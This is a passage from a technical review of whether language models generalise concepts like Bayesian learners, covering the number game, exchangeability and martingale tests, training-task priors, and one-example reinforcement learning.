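The yes-or-no format probably exaggerates the difference. After 16, the same Bayesian learner gives a probability above one half to only two other numbers, 64 (0.68) and 4 (0.59). If it had to answer yes or no and always chose the likelier answer, it would also seem to have hardly generalised. People's averaged answers are graded partly because different people answer differently, while a model may give the same answer every time. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because after 43 the Bayesian learner would accept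 neighbours such as 44 (0.69), and o1-mini did not.

In the table, removing the size principle moved the baseline model slightly closer to people's answers, from 0.36 to 0.33. People's judgements in this dataset are therefore weak evidence for the size principle, and a language model that differs from people may not be further from the theory than they are.

Language models can extend a property from a single case, at least during training. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight creatures or things with made-up names and arranged them in a family tree by the properties they shared. They mixed sentences about them into the pretraining text of models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. One property appeared with only one of the eight. For the closest relative of that one, the models gave the property a higher probability than comparable properties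 from more distant branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties that defined the tree.

With the same amount of data, larger models generalised less along the tree. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the larger models memorised individual facts faster and so had less need of categories. Unlike in the number game, the models saw sentences about the single case repeatedly, but the result is another reason not to assume that more capable models extend concepts further.

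### Does reasoning explain the difference?

The two number-game studies seem to contradict each other. Padmanabhan and colleagues found almost no preference for smaller concepts without special prompts, while Bazigaran and Sohn found a model that preferred the smallest concept possible. One obvious explanation is that o1-mini reasons before it answers and the other models don't.

GPT-4o's results give this explanation some support. When worked examples of reasoning were added to the prompt, its rate of "yes" answers fell from 34 to 11 per cent for numbers and from 85 to 21 per cent for cities. But the same change raised GPT-3.5's rate for numbers from 4 to 38 per cent, and Llama's rate for cities from 76 to 98 per cent. Both worked examples in the number prompt also used four numbers and a simple rule, so besides prompting the models to reason, they may have suggested what kind of rule to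 look for.

Bazigaran and Sohn also tested models without built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to generalise beyond the examples, much like o1-mini after one example. Llama-3-8B often accepted nearly every number, as it did in Padmanabhan and colleagues' study. A model can therefore generalise very narrowly without built-in reasoning, and the two studies disagree at least partly because they tested different models. Neither study cleanly compares one model with its reasoning on and off.

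Reasoning may instead make a model commit to one rule and stop averaging over hypotheses. A model that writes down a rule and then applies it discards the other hypotheses, including ones that were nearly as plausible. In Bazigaran and Sohn's table, both versions without averaging fit o1-mini better than the baseline did.

Results from other rule-learning tasks are consistent with this idea. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) reports that models became less accurate when they had to propose a rule before applying it. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers sampled several lines of reasoning and combined the answers, which resembles hypothesis averaging. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) compares eight models on four games with ordinary rules and hidden special ones. Models without built-in reasoning did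 better on the special rules. The paper's explanation is that an early mistake can cause errors in later steps.

These experiments measured whether models found the right rule, not how broadly they extended an ambiguous one. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which tests more recent models on rule discovery, cites evidence that written reasoning sometimes helps induction and sometimes hurts it. So it is too early to say that reasoning narrows a model's concepts.

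### Proposing hypotheses and weighing them

An earlier system combined a language model with an explicit calculation. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) had OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, propose up to about 100 English descriptions of the hidden concept. The system translated each description into a short program and ran it on the numbers from 1 to 100 to find the concept's members. It then weighted each proposal by its prior and by the likelihood of the examples. The likelihood is the mixture of strong and weak sampling that Navarro, Dry and Lee proposed, except that an example outside the concept makes a proposal less probable instead of ruling it out. A proposal with fewer members therefore gains weight with each example it fits. To judge a new number, the system averaged over the proposals.

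Ellis compared the system with ratings from eight people in Tenenbaum's original experiments. With a prior tuned on human ratings, the system very closely matched ratings left out of the tuning, using 50 to 100 proposals instead of more than 5,000 hypotheses. GPT-4 alone gave clearly different answers from people. On the "wudsy" task, in which people learn logical rules about shapes, the system explained 81 per cent of the variance in people's answers, much more than GPT-4 alone.

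The result is partly due to tuning. Ellis fitted about 400 parameters, nearly all of them in the prior, and the number-game ratings left out of the tuning came from the same few sets of examples as the ratings used in it. Still, the system shows that a language model of that period could supply good hypotheses even when it did not weigh them well in its own answers. The property lists had a similar effect on GPT-4o two years later, although there the researchers supplied the hypotheses and the model weighed them.

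A neural network can also learn to do the weighing itself. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a transformer with 30 million weights on 100,000 artificial rounds of the number game. For each round, they picked a concept according to Tenenbaum's prior and drew examples from inside it. On 51 new sets of examples, the network's answers correlated at 0.997 with those of the exact Bayesian model. A transformer can therefore learn to narrow a concept almost exactly as the size principle prescribes when its training examples are generated this way. A general language model, by contrast, has trained on text in which examples appear for many different reasons.

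In the same experiment, the Bayesian model matched people imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.66 between its answers and theirs. When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior for each hypothesis to the human data, the correlation rose only to 0.67. When they also let the likelihoods vary freely, it reached 0.78, and the network reached 0.81 after further training on human answers. So changing the prior alone is not enough to match people in the number game. For example, given the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53, but people mostly miss that rule or find it unconvincing.

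### Newer models

Most of the models in these direct tests are now old. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models released up to April 2026 on *CogGym*, a collection of 258 psychology experiments, including the number game, that researchers can run on both people and AI models. Larger models generally matched people better. On the text experiments, the best model explained 59 per cent of the variance in people's average answers. The figure for predicting people's answers from other people's answers was 93 per cent.

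In one case from the number game, the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether the program was likely to produce 41. Two of 11 people said yes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 said yes in all ten attempts, because all the numbers were odd. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models adopt the first compact rule that fits, while people also consider how close the numbers are. They chose this case for its large disagreement, so it isn't typical.

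It is also consistent with Bayesian inference. Suppose a Bayesian learner puts half its prior on rules and half on intervals. The only rule that fits the three examples is "odd numbers", which gets a posterior probability of only 0.15. But many of the intervals that contain all three examples also contain 41, so the learner gives 41 a probability of 0.88. The models agree with this learner about 41, but people don't.

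Asking whether 40 and 91 belong to the concept would separate the explanations better. The same Bayesian learner gives 40 a probability of 0.79, because it is close to the examples, and 91 a probability of only 0.17. A model using the rule "odd numbers" would reject 40 and accept 91.

Wu and colleagues also found that repeated answers from a model vary less than answers from different people. Across their experiments, GPT-5.2 showed 72 per cent of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 per cent and Claude Opus 10 per cent. An experimenter who averages ten runs may therefore see a sharp rule even if the model is unsure. A better method is to ask the model for a probability, or to read the probability of "yes" directly where the developer makes it available.

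Language models don't always give good probabilities when asked for them. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) described situations such as a series of sports matches to language models and asked how strong a player was. They compared the answers with posteriors computed by a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were further from the posteriors than the much older Llama-3-8B's were.

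A smaller test used one scenario, changed step by step so that the evidence for a player's strength kept growing. Llama's estimates rose but levelled off too early. After fine-tuning on thousands of computed posteriors, its estimates kept rising and stayed closer to the computed answers. Those answers are only as reliable as the assumptions in the programs that produced them, which a language model wrote, so some of Gemini's apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about the scenario. Still, the result does not support the idea that more capable models automatically come closer to Bayesian answers.

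### Varying how the examples were chosen

None of these experiments tests the assumption behind the size principle, which is that the examples are drawn at random from the concept. The number-game prompt describes the examples as produced by the program, which suggests strong sampling, and Ellis's prompt for Codex describes them as "random examples". A model might narrow a concept because it treats the examples as draws from it, or because it always favours specific rules. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the examples and questions fixed and changing only the prompt's description of how the examples were chosen.

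The choice of examples also matters, because some additions eliminate no rules. Four of the 33 rules fit 60 and 80: numbers ending in zero, multiples of five, multiples of four and even numbers. All four also fit 20 and 40, so adding those numbers eliminates none of them. Any narrowing among these rules must come from the size principle or some other preference for specific concepts. The predictions for 24 below assume a uniform prior over the rules.

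| What the prompt says about the examples | Probability of 24 after 60 and 80 | Probability of 24 after 60, 80, 20 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The program picked them at random from the numbers it accepts | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Someone who didn't know the rule picked them, and the program accepted them all | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second description in the prompt must make clear that the person chose the numbers before learning the answers and reported every result. If the person instead tried numbers at random and reported only the ones the program accepted, those numbers would be random draws from the concept, and the size principle would apply.

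A further version could say that a teacher chose the examples. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, describe a standard model of this, in which a teacher prefers examples that make a learner more likely to infer the right concept:

P(teacher picks d | h) = P(learner infers h | d)^α / Σ P(learner infers h | d′)^α.

Here d is a set of examples, the sum runs over every set d′ that the teacher could have picked, and α controls how strongly the teacher favours helpful sets. Random draws with replacement are as likely to give 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but the second set illustrates even numbers better. A teacher who meant "even numbers" would also be unlikely to offer only multiples of ten. A learner who sees only multiples of ten and trusts the teacher should therefore doubt "even numbers" even more than a learner who sees the same examples drawn at random.

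Existing experiments come close to this test but don't run it. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) examines how wording affects the way models extend a property. People extend a property to a new bear most readily after hearing that "all bears" have it, less after "bears" and least after "some bears". But these phrases change what the speaker claims about the category, not how the examples were chosen.

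In a related task from 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them test other triples. A "yes" to 8, 10, 12 gives a learner no reason to favour "even numbers going up by two" over "any increasing numbers", because the learner chose the triple and both rules allow it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses this task to study whether models test only triples that fit their current guess. It cites an earlier test in which models could try up to 30 triples, and the best model found the rule 26 per cent of the time. Narrowing the rule without justification could contribute to such failures, but so could choosing triples poorly.

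If a model narrows the concept when told that the program drew the examples, and much less when told that an uninformed person picked them, similarity to the examples can't explain the difference, because the examples are the same. If it narrows equally in both cases, it favours specific concepts but doesn't take the sampling into account. If it narrows in neither case, the size principle doesn't describe its behaviour in this task, whatever its prior over the rules.

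People should answer the same questions as the models, because people may not follow the size principle either. Fernbach's students read similar descriptions of how facts were chosen and shifted their judgements in the predicted direction, but mostly didn't follow the principle. The experimenter should also avoid the usual cover story, because a model that recognises the number game might work out the textbook answer instead of showing how it normally extends a concept. When Wu and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the materials from 175 experiments with the names removed, it gave the exact title of the original paper for 29 of them, although they found no significant link between recognising an experiment and matching people's answers.

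## Are a model's beliefs consistent enough to be a posterior?

The tests of narrowing compared language models with Bayesian learners whose prior and hypothesis space the researchers had chosen. When their results differ, a defender of the theory can always reply that the language model has a different prior. But a different prior can't explain a violation of exchangeability or the martingale property, because every Bayesian learner that treats its examples as independent draws from one fixed concept has both properties, whatever its prior.

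### Two conditions that hold for any prior

Exchangeability means the order of the examples makes no difference. In the number game, the likelihood of 16, 8, 2 and 64 is a product of four factors, one for each number, and reordering the factors doesn't change the product. A learner that sees 64 first therefore ends up with the same posterior as one that sees it last.

The martingale property means that a learner's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to have after the next example. Suppose a source produces "yes" or "no" at an unknown rate, and the learner starts out thinking every rate equally plausible. After k "yes" outcomes out of n, it gives "yes" a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), so after two "yes" and one "no" the probability is 3/5. Another "yes" would raise it to 4/6, and a "no" would lower it to 3/6. The learner expects these outcomes with probabilities 3/5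 and 2/5, so its expected future belief is

3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 18/30 = 3/5.

The same holds for the posterior of any concept h. If x stands for the next example, Bayes' rule gives

Σ p(x | X) p(h | X, x) = Σ p(x | h) p(h | X) = p(h | X),

where the sums run over every possible x. The last step works because the probabilities of the possible examples under h add up to one. The prior could be anything.

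This is compatible with the size principle, under which a learner can expect to narrow its concept, because narrowing in most cases can still leave the average unchanged. After 16 alone, the learner with 33 rules gives 12 a probability of 0.08. Suppose the next number comes from the learner's own predictions. About 3.5 per cent of the time, it will be a number such as 20, which eliminates every rule that excludes 12 and so raises the probability of 12 to 1. The rest of the time, the probability will fall to about 0.05 on average. The average across all cases is still 0.08.

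A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti makes exchangeability a test of the whole Bayesian account. If a learner's predictions are exchangeable for sequences of any length, they match those of a Bayesian learner with some prior, even if nobody designed the learner that way; otherwise, no prior can reproduce them. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so predictions that violate it also rule out every prior. The Bayesian account is therefore testable, despite critics' complaint that modellers can fit anything by adjusting the prior.

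A learner that assumes the source may change over time can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still reach different conclusions when the same outcomes come in a different order, because recent outcomes are better evidence about the present. Failing the test therefore refutes the claim that a model infers one fixed concept from independent examples, but it doesn't rule out every Bayesian account of the model.

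### Coin tosses, random numbers and patients

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. The data were coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, or descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. The researchers stated in the prompt that the data were independent draws from the same distribution. They showed each model between 20 and 100 outcomes, then had it continue the sequence many times.

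The researchers compared the average of the first half of each continuation with that of the second half. Under the martingale property, the two should differ only by chance. They also checked whether each outcome was as closely related to outcomes further ahead as to the next one. In a Bayesian learner's continuation, the outcomes are related only because they share an unknown rate, so the distance between them shouldn't matter. To allow for chance, they ran a Bayesian learner through the same procedure and checked whether the language models' results fell within the range of its results.

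With 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models passed when the models generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more frequent when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient data. Falck and colleagues also found that Llama-2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty about a coin's rate shrank too slowly as the number of tosses grew. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

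That conclusion is correct if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian, but failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 100 steps, even if its initial belief was sound. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem, so they concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. They also suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3.

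Agarwal and colleagues found that small transformers trained on a single artificial task can come much closer to an exact posterior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the whole posterior of such a network from its continuations. They gave it 32 outcomes, 5 of them ones, and had it continue the sequence many times. The proportion of ones varied between the completed sequences, and the distribution of these proportions closely matched the exact posterior.

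This method recovers a network's beliefs only if the network's predictions become close to exchangeable in the long run, which is hard to verify. On unfamiliar prompts in another task, the beliefs it recovered matched neither of the posteriors Aswadi and colleagues had calculated. They couldn't tell whether the mismatch came from the network or the method.

### Does averaging over orders rescue the theory?

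Supporters of the Bayesian view can reply that order effects come from the way transformers represent position. A transformer adds information about position to its tokens, so "yes, yes, no" and "no, yes, yes" are different inputs and may produce different predictions. According to this argument, the model has extracted the right evidence, but position shifts its answer by an amount that depends on the order. Averaging the predictions over many orders should remove this shift, so the model would be Bayesian in expectation, although not on any particular prompt.

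Log loss lends this argument some support. Let q_σ(y) be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y when the examples are in order σ, and let q̄(y) be its average over all orders. Because the logarithm curves downwards,

average of −log q_σ(y) ≥ −log q̄(y).

The difference is the extra loss from using a single order instead of averaging over orders, and it can be small even when the answers vary a lot. If one order gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.5, the average loss is 0.66 bits. The averaged prediction, 0.65, has a loss of 0.62 bits. The two probabilities differ by 30 percentage points, but averaging them reduces the loss by only 0.04 bits, so pretraining only weakly favours making the answers consistent.

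But averaging over orders would make any learner insensitive to order, including one that only compares new items with stored examples. Nor does this insensitivity guarantee the martingale property. Suppose a learner gives "yes" a probability of

(k + 1)² / [(k + 1)² + (n − k + 1)²].

Suppose a learner's predictions depend only on how many times each outcome has occurred, so order doesn't matter. After two "yes" outcomes and one "no", it gives "yes" a probability of 9/13, or 0.69. After the next outcome, that probability will be either 0.80 or 0.50, which averages 0.71 when weighted by the learner's own predictions. The learner therefore expects its belief to rise, which a Bayesian learner never does. Averaged predictions would support the Bayesian view only if they matched an exact posterior, or at least also passed the martingale test, which requires the expected next prediction to equal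 the current one.

Position information may also not be the only cause of order effects. A language model processes the first example without access to the later ones, which would make order available to it even without explicit positions. Order often matters in ordinary text, as when a later statement corrects an earlier one, so learning to use it should help a model predict text. Someone who uses a model normally gets an answer based on one order, so an average over orders, which a researcher could compute, does not describe the belief behind that answer.

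### Order effects in newer models

The effect of example order depends on the task. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, a 2026 paper on which examples in a prompt affect a model's answer, reordering the examples changed the loss by only about 11 per cent of its mean on text classification and linear regression. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that order also mattered little on tasks without reasoning when the prompt contained many examples. When the examples included worked reasoning, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew. However, worked solutions may build on each other, so they aren't necessarily independent.

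*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it measured on an arithmetic task gave more weight to recent messages. Such weighting can still satisfy the martingale property. Suppose a learner starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each "yes" and towards 0 after each "no". Its expected belief never changes, as the property requires, but it ends at 0.48 after "yes, no" and at 0.52 after "no, yes". Because the order matters, its predictions are not exchangeable, and no prior over fixed rates can describe them.

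*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite bias, in which models give extra weight to early evidence. The researchers gave models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis and asked how probable the hypothesis was. A version of the open model Qwen3 that they had trained on this task forecast more accurately than any other model they tested, but it still gave early evidence extra weight, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.26. Letting models reason in writing reduced this bias but didn't necessarily remove it.

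Igoe and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and both changed their probabilities more after each result than the eventual outcomes justified. A Bayesian learner that overestimated the reliability of the experiments would overreact too, so this finding shows poor calibration rather than inconsistent beliefs.

### The same tosses as a list and as a count

A Bayesian learner should also draw the same conclusion from a list of 64 coin tosses as from a count of the heads and tails, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the coin's probability of landing heads. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms in nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion weights.

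The same prediction can rest on different amounts of evidence. With a uniform prior, 4 heads in 8 tosses and 32 heads in 64 both give a probability of 0.5. If 16 more tosses include 12 heads, the probability rises to 0.65 in the first case but only to 0.55 in the second. Li and colleagues therefore added 16 tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many tosses its earlier belief was equivalent to.

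The answer should have been 64 for both forms, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the counts. The largest models came no closer than the smallest. Discounting repeated evidence could explain why models treat the list as fewer than 64 tosses, but not why they sometimes treat the counts as more than 64. Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the strength of their evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running total.

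The results with written reasoning fit this explanation. Three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. The original 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were given as a list or a summary. Of three newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also treated both forms as about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Written reasoning can therefore make beliefs about a coin more consistent, at least when the evidence reduces to two numbers that the model can write down.

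### Asking the same question repeatedly

The martingale property also applies to ordinary questions. A model's own answer gives it no new information about the world, so reading that answer shouldn't change its belief in a predictable direction. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this idea to written reasoning by testing whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. It would if reasoning tended to reinforce the initial belief.

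In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with its previous answers still in the prompt. Because there were only a few possible answers, they could read the model's exact probability for each. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised.

Two methods reduced the drift. One was to ask the question separately several times and put these "seed" answers in the prompt before the repeated answering began. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions matched the average of its later ones. Fine-tuning reduced the drift in both Llama and another open model, OLMo-3-7B, on three sets of questions, although the training questions came from only one of them. Combining the two methods worked best.

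Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it. If a model picks A or B at random and then alternates between them, the average probability of A is one half at every step. But once the model has answered A, it is certain to answer B next and then A again, so its belief swings predictably between the two. To pass the martingale test, a model's expected next belief must equal its current belief after every possible history, not just on average across histories.

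A stable belief can also be less accurate. Without seed answers, Llama's repeated answers led to the right choice on 50 per cent of the questions in one set, compared with 78 per cent when it answered once in the usual way. With five seed answers, accuracy returned to 78 per cent. The instruction to answer repeatedly included a sample output with a mixture of letters, which may have changed the model's behaviour. If so, some of the drift came from the unusual format, and the stable probabilities may not be the model's initial belief.

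### What drift means for a few examples

The drift was largest when the context was shortest, which is a problem for a theory about learning from a few examples. Falck and colleagues showed their models at least 20 outcomes before testing them, so the tests the models passed are little evidence of how consistent the models are after only one or two outcomes.

If the same drift occurs when a model learns a concept, no single prior will describe the model. A prior that fits its answers after one example could give the wrong predictions after three, even with the correct likelihood. This is still a prediction, because Kim and colleagues measured how a model responds to its own answers, not to new examples of a concept.

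The number game can test this consistency directly. A researcher could give a model the number 16, ask how likely 12 is to belong to the concept, and then have the model draw another number as the program would. The researcher would add that number to the prompt and ask about 12 again. Over many repetitions, the average of the second answers should equal the first answer. If it doesn't, and the model treats the program's draws as independent, then no prior over fixed rules can explain the model's answers.

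## Where the assumption of a few examples fails

A learner can settle on a concept that fits every example and is still wrong. Tenenbaum's theory assumes that the learner already has a suitable prior and hypothesis space, that the examples are drawn independently from the concept, and that the number of examples therefore measures the evidence. These assumptions are reasonable for a person playing the number game, but a language model gets its prior from training, and developers often teach it a behaviour with thousands of very similar examples.

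### A prior learned from training tasks

A prior learned from training data might cover only the tasks in those data, or it might cover the wider family they belong to. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, investigated this with small transformers. Each task had eight hidden coefficients, and the transformer had to predict the sum of eight numbers weighted by those coefficients, using up to 16 noisy examples in its prompt. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in the training data and compared each transformer with two ideal Bayesian predictors, one whose prior covered only the training tasks and one whose prior covered all possible coefficients.

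With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor with the narrow prior, doing well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it became more like the predictor with the broad prior and could solve new tasks too. There was a threshold between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the narrow predictor, and above it, closer to the broad one.

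This success on new tasks is puzzling because the predictor with the narrow prior has the lowest possible loss on the training data. A transformer that behaves like the broad predictor has therefore not fully minimised its training loss. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior can't fully explain learning from a prompt.

### More evidence for the wrong urn

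Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behaviour in three settings, including one in which a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next. The predictor with the narrow prior, which they call "memorising", averages over the training urns that the balls might have come from. The predictor with the broad prior, which they call "generalising", estimates the urn's mixture from the balls themselves.

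For example, one learner believes that an urn must contain 20, 50 or 90 per cent red balls, and considers these three equally plausible. Another considers every percentage equally plausible. Both see balls drawn from a new urn in which 70 per cent are red. The table assumes that exactly 70 per cent of the balls drawn are red.

| Draws | Red balls | Odds of the 50% urn over the 90% urn | Probability of red, three urns | Probability of red, uniform prior |
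|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 14 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 35 | 35 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 70 | 1,260 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

After 100 draws, the learner with three urns favours the 50 per cent urn by about 1,260 to 1. Drawing 70 red and 30 white balls is unlikely from either the 50 or the 90 per cent urn, but it is much less likely from the 90 per cent urn. The learner predicts better after 10 draws than after 100, because at first it averages over these two wrong urns and the average happens to be close to the truth. Further draws make it more confident in just one of them, so its predictions get worse.

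The learner follows Bayes' rule throughout, so its predictions are exchangeable and have the martingale property, and testing for these properties wouldn't reveal the problem. The posterior can't reveal the problem either, because it only compares the three urns with one another. Someone would have to compare the predictions with the draws to discover that red keeps coming up more than half the time.

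### Why training would produce a broad prior

Wurgaft and colleagues explain why a transformer might generalise even though memorising gives a lower training loss. They treat training as a contest between the two predictors, in which the memorising one fits the data better but is more complicated, since it has to store every task. They write the log odds in favour of memorising as

log odds = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C.

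Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. Each predictor's complexity was estimated by measuring how far ordinary compression programs could shrink its code and data. The constants γ and α determine how fast evidence accumulates. The transformer's predictions should be an average of the two predictors' answers, weighted by these odds.

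Early in training, N is small, so the complexity penalty outweighs the difference in loss and the transformer generalises. As N grows, the difference in loss can outweigh the penalty, and the transformer switches to memorising. This would explain the finding in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that some networks first learned to generalise and later went back to the processes they had stored.

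The formula also gives the amount of training at which the switch happens:

N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, doubling C and halving ΔL makes the switch take 16 times as long. Adding tasks to the training data raises C, because the memorising predictor has more to store. It also lowers ΔL, because with thousands of urns in the data almost any new urn resembles one of them. On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found marks a long delay rather than a permanent change. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that transformers trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising.

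The account fits the experiments well. For each setting, the researchers adjusted only three numbers, one of which controls the size of the complexity penalty. They then predicted the transformers' answers for many different amounts of training and numbers of tasks. The predictions explained 97 per cent of the variance in the regression setting and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformers' answers in the urn setting.

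Whether the transformers count as Bayesian depends on the prior assumed. Raventós and colleagues called them non-Bayesian because they departed from the best predictor for their training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same behaviour can be Bayesian for a learner that also prefers simple solutions. Critics of Bayesian modelling could fairly object that this rescues the theory by adding another prior, but the added prior makes testable predictions about when a network will switch, which a prior chosen to fit a single result would not.

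These experiments used small networks and settings in which two predictors explain nearly all of the networks' behaviour. A large language model learns from many kinds of task, some common in its training text and some rare. It may therefore have a broad prior for some concepts and a narrow one for others, and a few examples in a prompt won't show which. Size could also matter, since Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and Raventós and colleagues found that larger ones needed more tasks before they generalised.

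### Examples with random labels

If pretraining has already given a model the right ability, the examples in a prompt may only have to indicate which ability to use. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) provided early evidence for this. Replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still helped by showing the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the answer format.

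A Bayesian learner could also produce this result, even though it seems to contradict the Bayesian account, in which the labels are evidence about the concept. Suppose the learner has to label reviews as positive or negative. Its main hypothesis is that the labels have their usual meaning, with one in ten wrong, and it gives a prior probability of about one in 1,000 to the labels being random. If it then sees 16 examples, half of them labelled correctly, those labels are about 3,500 times as probable under the random hypothesis as under the main one. The learner would therefore conclude that the labels are probably random.

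The learner's probability for the correct label of a new review therefore falls from 0.90 to about 0.59. But the correct label is still its top answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model ignored the random labels or became less confident because of them.

Models probably don't ignore labels in general, since Llama eventually learned the swapped sentiment labels in Bigelow and colleagues' later experiment. Swapped labels all support the same alternative labelling, whereas random labels partly cancel out. The 2022 result therefore shows that a model can perform well without correct labels, but it doesn't rule out that the model can learn from them.

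### Reinforcement learning from one example

Training on a single example can also bring out an ability that a model already has. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems many times, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba, on one problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems.

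One of the most effective problems was to calculate the wind's speed from its pressure on a sail. Before training, the model gave the correct value to one decimal place, 12.7, in 58 per cent of 128 attempts. It answered 12.8 in only 6 per cent, but the data set listed 12.8 as the correct answer, so the program rewarded that answer.

Bayes' rule limits how much a learner could find out from such an example. A likelihood can't be greater than 1, so for any hypothesis h and example x,

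p(h | x) ≤ p(h) / p(x).

The model gave 12.8 a probability of about 1/16, so learning that this was the expected answer could make any hypothesis at most 16 times as probable. A hypothesis would need a prior probability of at least 3 per cent to end up more likely than not. Reinforcement learning doesn't follow Bayes' rule, but the bound shows that one answer contains far too little information to teach a model algebra from scratch.

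The pattern of improvement also suggests that the example brought out existing abilities. After training on one geometry problem, the model's algebra score rose from 37 to 90 per cent. Training on a problem from the same field didn't always help most. One number theory problem raised the number theory score to 66 per cent, while a precalculus problem raised it to 82 per cent. If the model had learned a concept from the example and extended it to similar cases, it should have improved most on problems close to the example.

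Much of the improvement came from better formatting. Before training, the model put its final answer in the required box in only 60 per cent of its responses to MATH500, and many responses ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on the sail problem again, but rewarded any answer the program could read, right or wrong. This raised the score to 65.4 per cent, while rewarding the listed answer raised it to 72.8 per cent. So about four fifths of the gain was possible without information about which answer was correct.

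The method did much less for a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which improved only from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent after training on the sail problem. Training on all 1,209 problems brought it to just 43.2 per cent, so the small gain wasn't due to having too few examples. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

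### Did the models remember the answers?

Other researchers found that even random rewards could help. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models in the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. A random reward contains no information about the intended concept, so any real improvement must come from the model or the training procedure.

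One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that results on such tests are unreliable, and introduces newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards gave stable improvements on these problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

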